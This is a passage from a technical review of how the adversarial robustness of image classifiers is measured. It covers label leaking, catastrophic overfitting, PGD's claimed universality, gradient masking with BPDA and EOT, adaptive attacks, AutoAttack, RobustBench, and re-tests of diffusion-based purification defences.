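Kurakin and colleagues also trained Inception v3 on FGSM examples and tested it with FGSM. The network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 87.0% of attacked images at ε = 16, so the attack appeared to help it. Putting these numbers into the identity that links accuracy under attack to ASR gives

ASR = 1 − 87.0/76.6 ≈ −13.6%

which is impossible for a share of images. The identity assumes that an attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, and here FGSM did so for at least 10% of the images.

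Kurakin and colleagues called the cause "label leaking." An FGSM perturbation depends on the correct label because FGSM computes it from the gradient of the loss for that label. The method is also so simple that a network trained on many FGSM examples can learn which perturbations go with which labels. Suppose the network would normally mistake a husky for a malamute. If FGSM adds a perturbation that the network has learned to associate with huskies, the network classifies the image correctly. The researchers say a label has leaked when the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the correct label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it.

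Their other training runs fit this account. A network that they trained and tested on one-step least-likely-class examples, which do not use the correct label, was less accurate under attack, as expected. It scored 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% at ε = 16. In a shorter comparison, they trained one network on standard FGSM examples, which use the correct label, and another on a variant that uses the network's predicted label. The two methods build the same perturbation whenever the prediction is right. Yet accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16 was 83.2% for the network trained with correct labels and 40.0% for the one trained with predicted labels, barely above the 36.7% of a network without adversarial training.

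The effect disappears with iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues presume that their output is too varied and unpredictable for a network to recognise. This is plausible because BIM's perturbation combines gradients from many points along a path that differs from image to image, but they did not test it separately.

Label leaking had gone unnoticed because it is easy to miss on a small scale. "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" reports a re-examination of the MNIST network from Goodfellow and colleagues' original FGSM work, which found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, far fewer than the errors the attack caused.

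They advised against evaluating robustness with FGSM or any other method that uses the correct label, and recommended one-step attacks that don't use it, for example by using the predicted label instead. This removes the leak, but an attack with a single step is still weak. The misleading 73.9% in the table came from an attack that never used the correct label. Later researchers mostly kept the correct label and used many steps, which deals with both problems.

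### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on FGSM examples can fail in a more drastic way, which Wong, Rice and Kolter named "catastrophic overfitting" in *Fast is better than free* (2020). FGSM training is attractive because it is cheap. With the same technical speed-ups, it took them 12 minutes on CIFAR-10, and training on seven-step PGD took 69. They tested their networks at ε = 8/255 using PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts:

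| FGSM variant used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the clean image, step of 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Clean accuracy doesn't show which two networks are defenceless, and accuracy under FGSM is misleading. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tested one CIFAR-10 network with both FGSM and PGD as it went through FGSM training. Until about epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), the two attacks gave similar results, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. Then, within an epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so a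 researcher who checked only FGSM would have concluded that the defence had become twice as good.

FGSM was therefore an adequate test of this network at one epoch but useless one epoch later. How well an attack measures robustness depends on the network as well as the attack, so validating an attack on one network is weak evidence that it will work as a test of another.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the collapse to a loss of local linearity. They measured linearity by the cosine between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. The cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse, so the gradient FGSM uses had become almost unrelated to nearby gradients. They also reproduced the collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise, and setting it to zero raised the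 cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

PGD with only a few steps can also overstate robustness. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) retrained a network on FGSM examples and saved it every few batches. During the collapse, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 then rose to 86%. Part of the reason may be that three such steps can move an entry by at most 6/255 from where it starts, while the budget was 8/255. Pan attributes the result to gradient masking. Ten steps may not always be enough either. In one of Pan's runs with a different training method, accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the validation images while robustness on the test images collapsed.

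Catastrophic overfitting also occurs with training attacks other than FGSM. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) defines it as overfitting to whichever weak attack is used in training, and reproduces it with a one-step version of DeepFool, which moves an input toward the nearest class boundary. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw it when training with two-step PGD at larger perturbation budgets.

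The cause is still disputed. Pan attributes it to the network's weights drifting in directions that barely affect the training loss. Along the path from a robust set of weights to a collapsed one, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD lost 69 to 77% of its value. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, write that a systematic explanation is still missing. They propose that the network responds to FGSM's perturbations as it would to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches its behaviour. On every account, the training attack stops being a useful test, so an evaluator does not need to settle the cause.

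### Does PGD stand in for all gradient attacks?

If one step is not enough and three may not be, an evaluator needs a reason to stop at PGD. Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD is "universal" among first-order attacks, which use only gradients. A network that resists PGD should then resist every other first-order attack, including future ones.

Their evidence was the experiment with 100,000 random restarts per image, in which the final losses were close together, with no outliers, on both normally trained and PGD-trained networks. The runs nevertheless ended about as far apart as random points within the budget, and in directions nearly at right angles to one another. If following gradients could lead to a much higher loss, some of the runs should have reached it. They conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might exist, but thought gradient methods would have trouble finding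 them. The argument resembles the usual approach in cryptography, which guarantees security only against attackers with limited computing power, except that here the limit is on the kind of information the attacker uses.

They also attacked their PGD-trained MNIST network with different compute budgets. Its clean accuracy was 98.8%, and ε was 0.3.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
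| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

These figures suggest that the strength of a PGD attack depends on how it is run. The network misclassified 6.8% of images under the 40-gradient attack and 10.7% under the 2,000-gradient attack, an increase of more than half. Accuracy was still falling at the largest compute budget, so the table doesn't show that 89.3% is the minimum. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, their network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, and they reported that other settings made no significant difference.

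Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, adversarially trained a network on downsampled ImageNet images and then briefly on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 57.4% under 20-step PGD, well above the best earlier result, and 57.2% under 100-step PGD. Marius Mosbach, an outside researcher, then ran a larger test of restarts on the network. An attack with 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts lowered its accuracy to 52.9%.

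Mosbach used 1,000 test images, so the two accuracies compared here come from different sets of images. With 1,000 images, chance alone can easily shift an accuracy near 50% by up to three points either way. The 1,000 restarts therefore probably lowered accuracy by one to seven points compared with 100 steps and no restarts, and the best single estimate is 4.3 points (57.2 minus 52.9). Running the attack without restarts on the same 1,000 images would have shown the difference directly.

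How can this happen if PGD's final losses are so consistent? One possibility is that a small share of starting points leads to a success. If this share is p for some image, the chance that at least one of n random starts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p = 0.1%, ten restarts find the adversarial example about 1% of the time, and 1,000 restarts find it about 63% of the time. Mądry and colleagues ran enough restarts to notice such starting points, but they plotted the results for only five images from each dataset. If 4.3% of images have adversarial examples that only many restarts can find, there is an 80% chance that five random images include none of them. A tight cluster of losses can also hide successes on images that the network only just classifies correctly.

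Their conjecture could therefore hold for typical images even if accuracy under an ordinary PGD run were well above robust accuracy. They also ran the restarts only on normally trained and PGD-trained networks, so the evidence does not cover every network. A network after catastrophic overfitting may behave quite differently.

### Steps and step sizes

Adding steps to PGD usually changes little after the first few dozen. The network that Hendrycks and colleagues tested lost 0.2 points of accuracy between 20 and 100 steps, and *MemLoss* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell from 52.23% at 40 steps to 52.13% at 200. More restarts also made only a slight difference to that network. Papers often present such results as a check against gradient masking. But the results show only that the attack has stopped improving with these settings, which can also happen when it gets stuck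 and misses adversarial examples that exist.

An attack can also run out of steps before it reaches the edge of the budget. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) follows up an odd earlier result in which PGD seemed weaker than FGSM against cybersecurity classifiers. The PGD attack took ten steps of 0.01, which can move an entry by 0.1 at most, while FGSM moves every entry by the full ε. At ε = 0.3, PGD could therefore cover only a third of the distance. PGD became steadily stronger as the step size grew, and it was stronger than FGSM at step sizes of 0.05 and above.

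The paper treats this as a peculiarity of tabular data whose columns share a common scale, but the same arithmetic applies to images. It recommends a step size of ε divided by the number of steps. With that size, an entry reaches the edge of the allowed range only if it never changes direction, so a somewhat larger step is safer. When PGD is weaker than FGSM on the same images, the attack is almost always badly configured, and comparing the two results is quick.

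Most papers keep only the end of an attack, but the intermediate steps also carry information. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD on three small networks for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. One network had normal training, and the other two had adversarial training at ε = 0.1 and at ε = 0.2. Durgule measured robust accuracy on all 10,000 test images, using PGD with 20 steps of a quarter of ε and three restarts:

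| Network | Clean accuracy | Under PGD, ε = 0.1 | Under PGD, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training at 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial training at 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule took 3,000 images that each network classified correctly and ran PGD once on each image from a random start. At every step, Durgule recorded the loss, the cosine between successive gradients, and whether the network still classified the image correctly. The number of steps to failure is the step at which the network first gives a wrong label.

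The normally trained network mostly failed after a single step. On the network trained at 0.1, some images failed early and others lasted many steps, while many images on the network trained at 0.2 had not failed after all 20. Average losses were similar for the two adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that the number of steps to failure distinguishes robust networks from weaker ones and that average loss does not, noting that the two networks' robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 differ by 60 points.

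The data don't fully support that conclusion. The recorded losses are for attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks' robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so similar losses are to be expected. To show that loss fails to reflect a large difference in robustness, Durgule would have to compare losses at ε = 0.2, where the difference is large. The published trajectory results also cover only one small architecture on one easy dataset.

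Recording the number of steps each image takes to fail is still useful because it shows how much each extra step raises the success rate. The share of images that have failed by step t is the success rate of a t-step attack that keeps any adversarial example it finds. If images are still failing at step 19, then 20 steps are too few.

A low cosine between gradients evidently does not prove that a network has collapsed, and running a stronger attack is a better test. At the first step, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the network trained at 0.2, although the network trained at 0.2 was more robust. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the cosine between gradients at the clean image and a random point, so their values are not directly comparable with these.

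### Restarts and rankings

Many papers use attacks to rank networks, and a ranking can still be correct when an error affects all the networks equally. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) checked this for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to weigh the patches against each other. The paper compared standard attention with differential attention, which computes two sets of weights and subtracts one from the other. In its main experiments, differential attention was generally easier to attack with small perturbations.

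Those experiments averaged the success rate over several PGD runs. The follow-up started PGD from three random points for each image. The networks included CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, and a version of it with differential attention. Success rates rose on all four datasets, as expected, but differential attention remained the more vulnerable design when only small perturbations were allowed. Most of these networks had no adversarial training, so the check is weak evidence about whether restarts would change the ranking of strong defences.

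*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) tests this kind of stability by ranking 20 encoders, the parts of networks that turn inputs into features, on a measure computed from PGD's perturbations. The rankings with one restart and with five had a rank correlation above 0.97, where 1 would mean the same order. One restart may therefore be enough for a broad ranking, but not for comparing two defences that differ by a single point, since neighbours can swap places even at a correlation of 0.97. Both rankings use ten-step PGD, so a network that defeats this attack for a spurious reason would rank too high in each.

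### Changing the loss

Adding steps or restarts doesn't change the loss that the attack maximizes, which is usually cross-entropy. An attack can instead use a loss based on the correct class's score minus the highest score of any wrong class, which is negative exactly when the network makes a mistake. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with a loss of this kind, from Carlini and Wagner, and found it slightly weaker than ordinary PGD. With 40 steps and one start, their MNIST network kept 94.0% accuracy under this attack and 93.2% under PGD with cross-entropy. A targeted attack using the same amount of compute was slightly stronger than both, reducing accuracy to 92.7%. They took the network's resistance to other attacks as support for PGD's universality, and the choice of loss did make little difference on these networks.

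The choice of attack seems to matter more on some newer defences. Pan compares results for CIFAR-10 defences at ε = 8/255 under 50-step PGD and under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes two versions of PGD that adapt their step size, one of which is targeted and uses a different loss. LIET and NuAT are methods for training networks on one-step adversarial examples with little compute.

| Defence | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack |
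|---|---|---|
| LIET | 55.97% | 49.99% |
| NuAT | 54.63% | 50.10% |
| Pan's method | 54.63% | 50.45% |

PGD overstated the accuracy of all three defences by 4.2 to 6.0 points, and these unequal errors changed the comparison between them. LIET led by 1.3 points under PGD, so a paper that relied on PGD would have reported it as the clear winner. Under AutoAttack LIET came last, but the differences were within a few tenths of a point, close to the variation between training runs, so the three defences were probably tied.

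AutoAttack changes the loss, the step sizes and the search method together, so these figures do not show how much the loss alone contributed. For Pan's networks, the two PGD-based attacks found nearly every success, and adding AutoAttack's other two attacks changed accuracy by at most 0.02 points. Most of the drop from 54.63% therefore came from following gradients more effectively. This counts against the practical reading of Mądry and colleagues' conjecture, that testing with ordinary PGD is enough to cover all gradient attacks. The conjecture itself remains open, because it concerned how high a gradient attack can push a single fixed loss.

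Pan also reports results for a separate set of strong attacks called constraint relaxation. On CIFAR-10, its results were within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's for all three defences, which is some evidence that neither misses many adversarial examples that the other can find. The results differed more for NuAT on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where AutoAttack left an average accuracy of 14.41% and constraint relaxation left 17.66%. Using only constraint relaxation would have given an accuracy estimate at least three points too high, and AutoAttack's figure may be too high as well.

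## Re-tests of published defences with stronger attacks

The people who propose a defence are normally the first to measure its robustness. Since 2018, other researchers have re-tested dozens of published defences with stronger attacks at the original perturbation budget, and have nearly always found lower robust accuracy. Many adversarially trained networks lost a few percentage points. Other defences lost 30 or more, usually because of gradient masking, in which the defence makes gradients useless to the attack but inputs that fool the classifier still exist within the budget.

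### How a defence masks its gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can do this. The simplest is to shatter the gradient, which means making it missing or wrong. Rounding the input does this, as the linear model used earlier to explain FGSM shows. That model chooses between two classes by the sign of 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃. The input (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) has a margin of 0.9, and FGSM with ε = 0.3 fools the model with (0.2, 0.7, 0.3), where the margin is −0.15. Suppose a defender rounds every entry to one decimal place before passing the input to the model.

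1. The clean input already has one decimal place, so its margin is still 0.9 and the model is still right.
2. Moving x₁ from 0.5 to 0.51 changes nothing, because 0.51 rounds back to 0.5. The same holds for every small move of every entry, so the gradient is (0, 0, 0).
3. FGSM adds ε × sign(0) = 0 to each entry and returns the clean input. BIM and ILLC never leave it either. All three have a success rate of 0% on this input, whatever the budget and however many steps they take. PGD stays wherever its random start puts it, so each run is a single blind guess with less than a 1% chance of success.
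4. The adversarial example (0.2, 0.7, 0.3) also has one decimal place. Rounding leaves it alone, and the model still gets it wrong.

To get round this, Athalye and colleagues use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which keeps the rounding when computing the model's output but leaves it out when computing the gradient. This works because rounding barely changes its input, so the gradient of the identity function is a good approximation. In the example, BPDA recovers the weights (2, −1, 0.5), and a single step produces the adversarial example again. For other components, the attacker uses the gradient of any smooth function that behaves similarly. The substitute gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack often needs more steps.

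A defence can also make its gradients random, for instance by adding noise to the image each time it classifies one. An attack that computes the gradient only once may then get a gradient that is mostly noise. Suppose the average gradient for some entry is 1, and the randomness adds an error with a standard deviation of 3. A single computation has the wrong sign about 37% of the time. Averaging 25 computations reduces the standard deviation to 0.6, and the sign is then wrong about 5% of the time. This averaging is called expectation over transformation (EOT), and here it requires 25 times as many gradient computations.

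Finally, gradients can vanish or explode. Some defences pass an image through a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in, and backpropagation multiplies the gradients of all the passes together. If every pass halves the gradient, 200 passes shrink it by a factor of 2²⁰⁰, and it rounds to zero in standard 32-bit arithmetic; if every pass doubles it, the result is too large to store. The attacker can avoid differentiating the loop. If the loop g leaves certain images unchanged, the attacker looks for a differentiable function h that produces only such images, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and searches over z instead of over x.

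Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" only for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. A network can also learn to mask its gradients during training, as happens in catastrophic overfitting.

### Nine defences from one conference

To see how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues tested all nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. One of the nine was a method for detecting adversarial examples. The researchers kept to each paper's threat model and ran between 100 and 10,000 steps of gradient descent, adding BPDA, EOT or the change of variables where needed.

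Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients. Under the new attacks, accuracy fell to 0% for four of them, 5% and 9% for two others, and 55% for the last, which its developers had tested on MNIST. In principle, the MNIST defence gives no protection, but imperfections in its components made the attack less effective. Three of the seven papers also proposed adding adversarial training, and the figures here are for their defences without it.

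The two defences that did not mask gradients used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031, and the other defence kept 15% at about half that ε.

### Adaptive attacks

The ICLR defences had mostly been tested against strong attacks, but those attacks were built for other models. Carlini and colleagues concluded that a serious test needs an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence. They consider ready-made attacks with default settings of very limited value, because developers tuned those attacks on older defences. The tester has to ask why existing attacks might fail on the new defence and change them accordingly.

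In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked 13 recent defences from the three main machine-learning conferences, including a few that detect attacks instead of resisting them, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13. The developers of 12 defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

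In the re-test, Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake in the original papers was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Another was to maximise a loss that does not track attack success, so even a perfect search could end on an image the model classifies correctly. Several papers also claimed that their defence worked better when combined with adversarial training, but the combination was less robust than adversarial training alone.

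One of the 13, called k-winners-take-all, sets all but the k largest outputs of each layer to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the scores change abruptly and the gradient is a poor guide to the scores even a short distance away. Its developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and running one of its four attacks with extra restarts reduced it to 7.40%. RobustBench cites 0.16% robust accuracy under Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack, but for a different, adversarially trained network with the same mechanism.

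### What AutoAttack's four parts are for

Designing an attack for every defence takes time and skill, so Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a test that anyone could run without adjusting anything. It combines four attacks that fail for different reasons.

APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an adaptive step size, which starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints, it checks whether fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or whether the highest loss found has stopped increasing. If either is true, it halves the step size and returns to the image with the highest loss so far. This rule would end the kind of alternation in the curved example, where BIM moved back and forth between two points and only every other step raised the loss.

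Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search with a different loss, once for each of the nine likeliest wrong classes. With z_y for the score of the correct class, z_t for the target's score, and z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ for the highest, third and fourth highest scores, the loss is

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

Because of the division, the targeted DLR loss doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Suppose a model gives the correct class 40, the target 4, and the next two classes 2 and 0. The loss is −36/39, or about −0.92. Dividing every score by ten gives the same value, −3.6/3.9. With cross-entropy, rounding can reduce the gradient to zero when the scores are large. One CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested kept 79.67% accuracy under APGD-CE but 41.16% under targeted APGD-DLR. They showed that dividing the network's scores by a constant made PGD on cross-entropy far more effective.

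FAB, also run for nine target classes, looks for the smallest change that produces an error, rather than for the highest loss within a fixed budget. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that help, so it could still make progress on the rounding example, where the other three attacks would have no gradient to follow.

| Part | What it is there to catch | Largest shortfall against the best of the four on the same model |
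|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Badly chosen step sizes | 89 points |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | Cross-entropy gradients that vanish | Under 12 points |
| FAB | Losses that mislead the search | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Gradients that are zero or wrong | 70 points |

Croce and Hein ran four attacks on more than 50 models from 35 papers. The best argument for running all four is that three of them, each used alone, would have made some broken defence look strong. Of the 49 models that used no randomness, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their papers had reported. The drop was over 10 percentage points for 13 models and over 30 for eight. The one model that did not drop scored 0.03 points higher than reported, and its developers had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. For randomised models, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step, and seven of nine results fell by more than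 10 points.

These corrections also changed the ranking of the defences. Adversarial interpolation training had reported 68.7% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, against 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 36.45%, while the older network's was 44.04%. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, but do not present it as the strongest possible attack.

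### Warning signs

Gradient masking often leaves signs in a paper's reported results. Athalye and colleagues list five, none of which should occur if the attack is working. The last column applies them to the rounding example, with BIM as the gradient attack.

| Warning sign | What it detects | Rounding example |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | The longer search is getting stuck | No, both score 0% |
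| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | The gradient is less use than having no gradient | Yes |
| Unlimited ε does not reach 100% success | The attack fails where success is certain to be possible | Yes |
| Success does not rise with ε | The attack is not using the room it has | Yes |
| Random sampling finds errors that the attack misses | Errors are common nearby, but the gradient does not lead to them | Yes |

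Running an attack with unlimited ε is an easy way to check it and requires no knowledge of the defence. The attacker can then replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a ship, so a success rate below 100% must be due to a flaw in the attack.

A paper that shows none of these signs can still overstate its defence's robustness. The signs come from comparing attacks with one another, or the same attack at different budgets, so they may not appear if a defence hinders all the attacks to a similar degree. In Croce and Hein's results, one CIFAR-10 network kept 56.64% accuracy under APGD-CE, a white-box attack, and 61.30% under Square Attack. The white-box attack was stronger, as expected, but the four attacks together reduced accuracy to 34.22%.

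Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that parametric noise injection passes the whole list. This defence adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add, and its developers had reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 100 ImageNet classes with adversarial training at ε = 4/255. Under ten-step PGD, its accuracy was 50.94% without the noise and 60.60% with it. When they averaged 25 gradients at each step, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.50%, below the figure without it, so the noise had made the network less robust. They recommend adding averaged gradients to the list, but warn that it may still not cover every case.

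### Masking in TRADES

Most researchers regarded adversarial training, including its popular variant TRADES, as safe from these problems. For example, *Guidance Through Surrogate*, a 2022 paper on a diagnostic attack, stated that TRADES does not suffer from masking. TRADES trains a network to label clean images correctly and to give similar probabilities to a clean image and its attacked version. A weight β sets how much the similarity counts.

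Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds. Two of them compare as follows:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular run | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable run | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

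The unstable network has about half the robust accuracy of the other, even though it does better on clean accuracy and against PGD. A researcher who picks the best of several runs by PGD would therefore choose the less robust network. Square Attack beats every white-box attack on the unstable network by more than six points, which is one of the warning signs.

Li and colleagues then trained ten networks at each of several settings and counted a run as unstable when accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. With β = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, all the runs were unstable. With β = 3, the number of unstable runs fell as the batch size (the number of images in each training step) increased, from ten of ten at 128 to seven at 256 and none at 512. With β = 6, one of thirty runs was unstable. A paper that reports only PGD results for TRADES with a small β therefore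 deserves a second test, though not all published TRADES results are suspect.

To spot the problem during training, they use the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), a measure from earlier work. It estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget if the linear approximation held from the image where the attack stopped. The FOSC should be near zero once an attack has converged, and it jumped in the unstable runs. However, it would miss shattered gradients. In the rounding example, the gradient is zero everywhere, so the FOSC is also zero, its best possible value.

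### Diffusion-based purification

Purification defences try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. The most prominent recent ones use a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. The defence adds random noise to the input, which should mask the attacker's changes, and then runs the diffusion model to recover a clean picture. The added noise makes the gradients random, and the denoising can take several hundred steps, so computing the full gradient takes a lot of memory and time.

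Re-tests of DiffPure, the best-known of these defences, show how much the shortcuts mattered. Its developers reported 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2022. They computed gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory but, as *NADD* (2026) notes, is not exact. A 2023 re-test found 51.13%. *ADBM* (2024) then used PGD with the full gradient, many steps and many random samples per step, and reported 45.83%. That test used 512 images, so chance alone could shift the result by about four points either way. Chance may therefore explain part of the drop from 51% to 46%, but the drop from 71% is far too large to be explained this way.

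Many developers had instead relied on BPDA. According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), they considered it the strongest available attack because it does not need the defence's gradients. But the simple form of BPDA assumes that the purifier barely changes its input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that this is roughly true of blurring and JPEG compression but not of diffusion models, which make structured changes even to clean images.

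*Keep It Real* (2025) describes a failed attack on a defence that uses a purifier. The attack computed gradients using a separate network trained to stand in for the purifier, and the training took about 2,000 GPU hours. On 100 images at ε = 8/255, the defended classifier's accuracy under attack was 69%, which was higher than without the attack and about what random noise would have given. The attack failed because the gradients carried no usable signal, so the result was not evidence of robustness. A later attack in the same paper succeeded.

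Randomness in a defence also makes the attack success rate depend on how many times each image is tested. Suppose a defended classifier mislabels an attacked image on 20% of its random draws. A single trial will probably record a failed attack, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has an 89% chance of causing at least one error. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reviews work by Kassis and colleagues, who found that single trials and faulty gradient code had inflated the reported robustness of purification. With both corrected, robustness collapsed even in versions that take a majority vote over many draws. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) offers the explanation that these defences get most of their robustness from randomness that hides the attack direction, and have little ability to remove the perturbation.

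Kassis and colleagues also devised an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits how different the image can look to a human viewer. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard diffusion purifiers have 0.0% accuracy under this attack. The threat model is different, so the result does not refute claims about an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. *TARO* proposes a new purifier that keeps much higher accuracy under the same attack, but this is weak evidence of robustness until someone tests the purifier with an attack designed for it.

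### Can a fixed test replace an adaptive one?

Adaptive attacks make it hard to compare defences fairly, because no two attacks are alike and a low success rate may reflect either a strong defence or an unimaginative tester. Tramèr and colleagues stress that the attacks must differ, writing that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

The attacker's skill matters only when an attack fails, because a successful attack counts no matter who found it. A fixed test can miss a mechanism that its designers never saw, and developers can tune a defence to it, knowingly or not. The RobustBench ranking has some clear cases in which developers added a component to an adversarially trained network and then measured a gain with AutoAttack. The last column of this table gives the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved since.

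| Added component | Dataset | Network without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse flattens small variations in a network's internal features, which affects gradients much as rounding does. The adapted attack used AutoAttack's own APGD, with BPDA to handle the new component. For the neural ODE block, attacking the original network and reusing the resulting images on the network with the block was enough. In all four rows, the robustness gain from the added component disappears. The networks without the component did not face an equally tailored attack, so the comparison is not good evidence that the additions did harm.

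Croce and colleagues designed RobustBench as a compromise between standardised and adaptive testing. It uses AutoAttack as a common baseline, publishes any lower robust accuracy that an adaptive attack achieves, and flags models on which AutoAttack looks unreliable, for instance because Square Attack outperforms the white-box attacks. It flagged k-winners-take-all and the neural ODE, but not MeanSparse. It excludes defences with zero gradients, randomness or an optimisation loop, because no standard test works on all of them. These exclusions make the ranking more trustworthy, but they leave out diffusion-based purification, where an independent test would be most useful.

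The best robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255 was 73.71% in April 2026, achieved by a very large network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. Its clean accuracy is 93.68%, so attacks succeed on at least 21% of the images it normally classifies correctly. The best robust accuracy for CIFAR-100 was 42.66%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed both networks in first place in June. That paper runs only three of AutoAttack's four attacks on a quarter of the test images, and its accuracies are about half a point higher than RobustBench's, so readers need to check which attacks and images a reported "AutoAttack accuracy" is based on.

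### Automating the tester

If adaptive attacks depend on skill, software may be able to supply it. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), an early attempt, automated the choice of which existing attacks to combine. Talluri's *AUTO-ART* uses the FOSC to screen models for gradient masking before running attacks that need more computation, and 92% of the models it flags do have masking. That figure excludes the dangerous cases, which are masked models that pass the screen.

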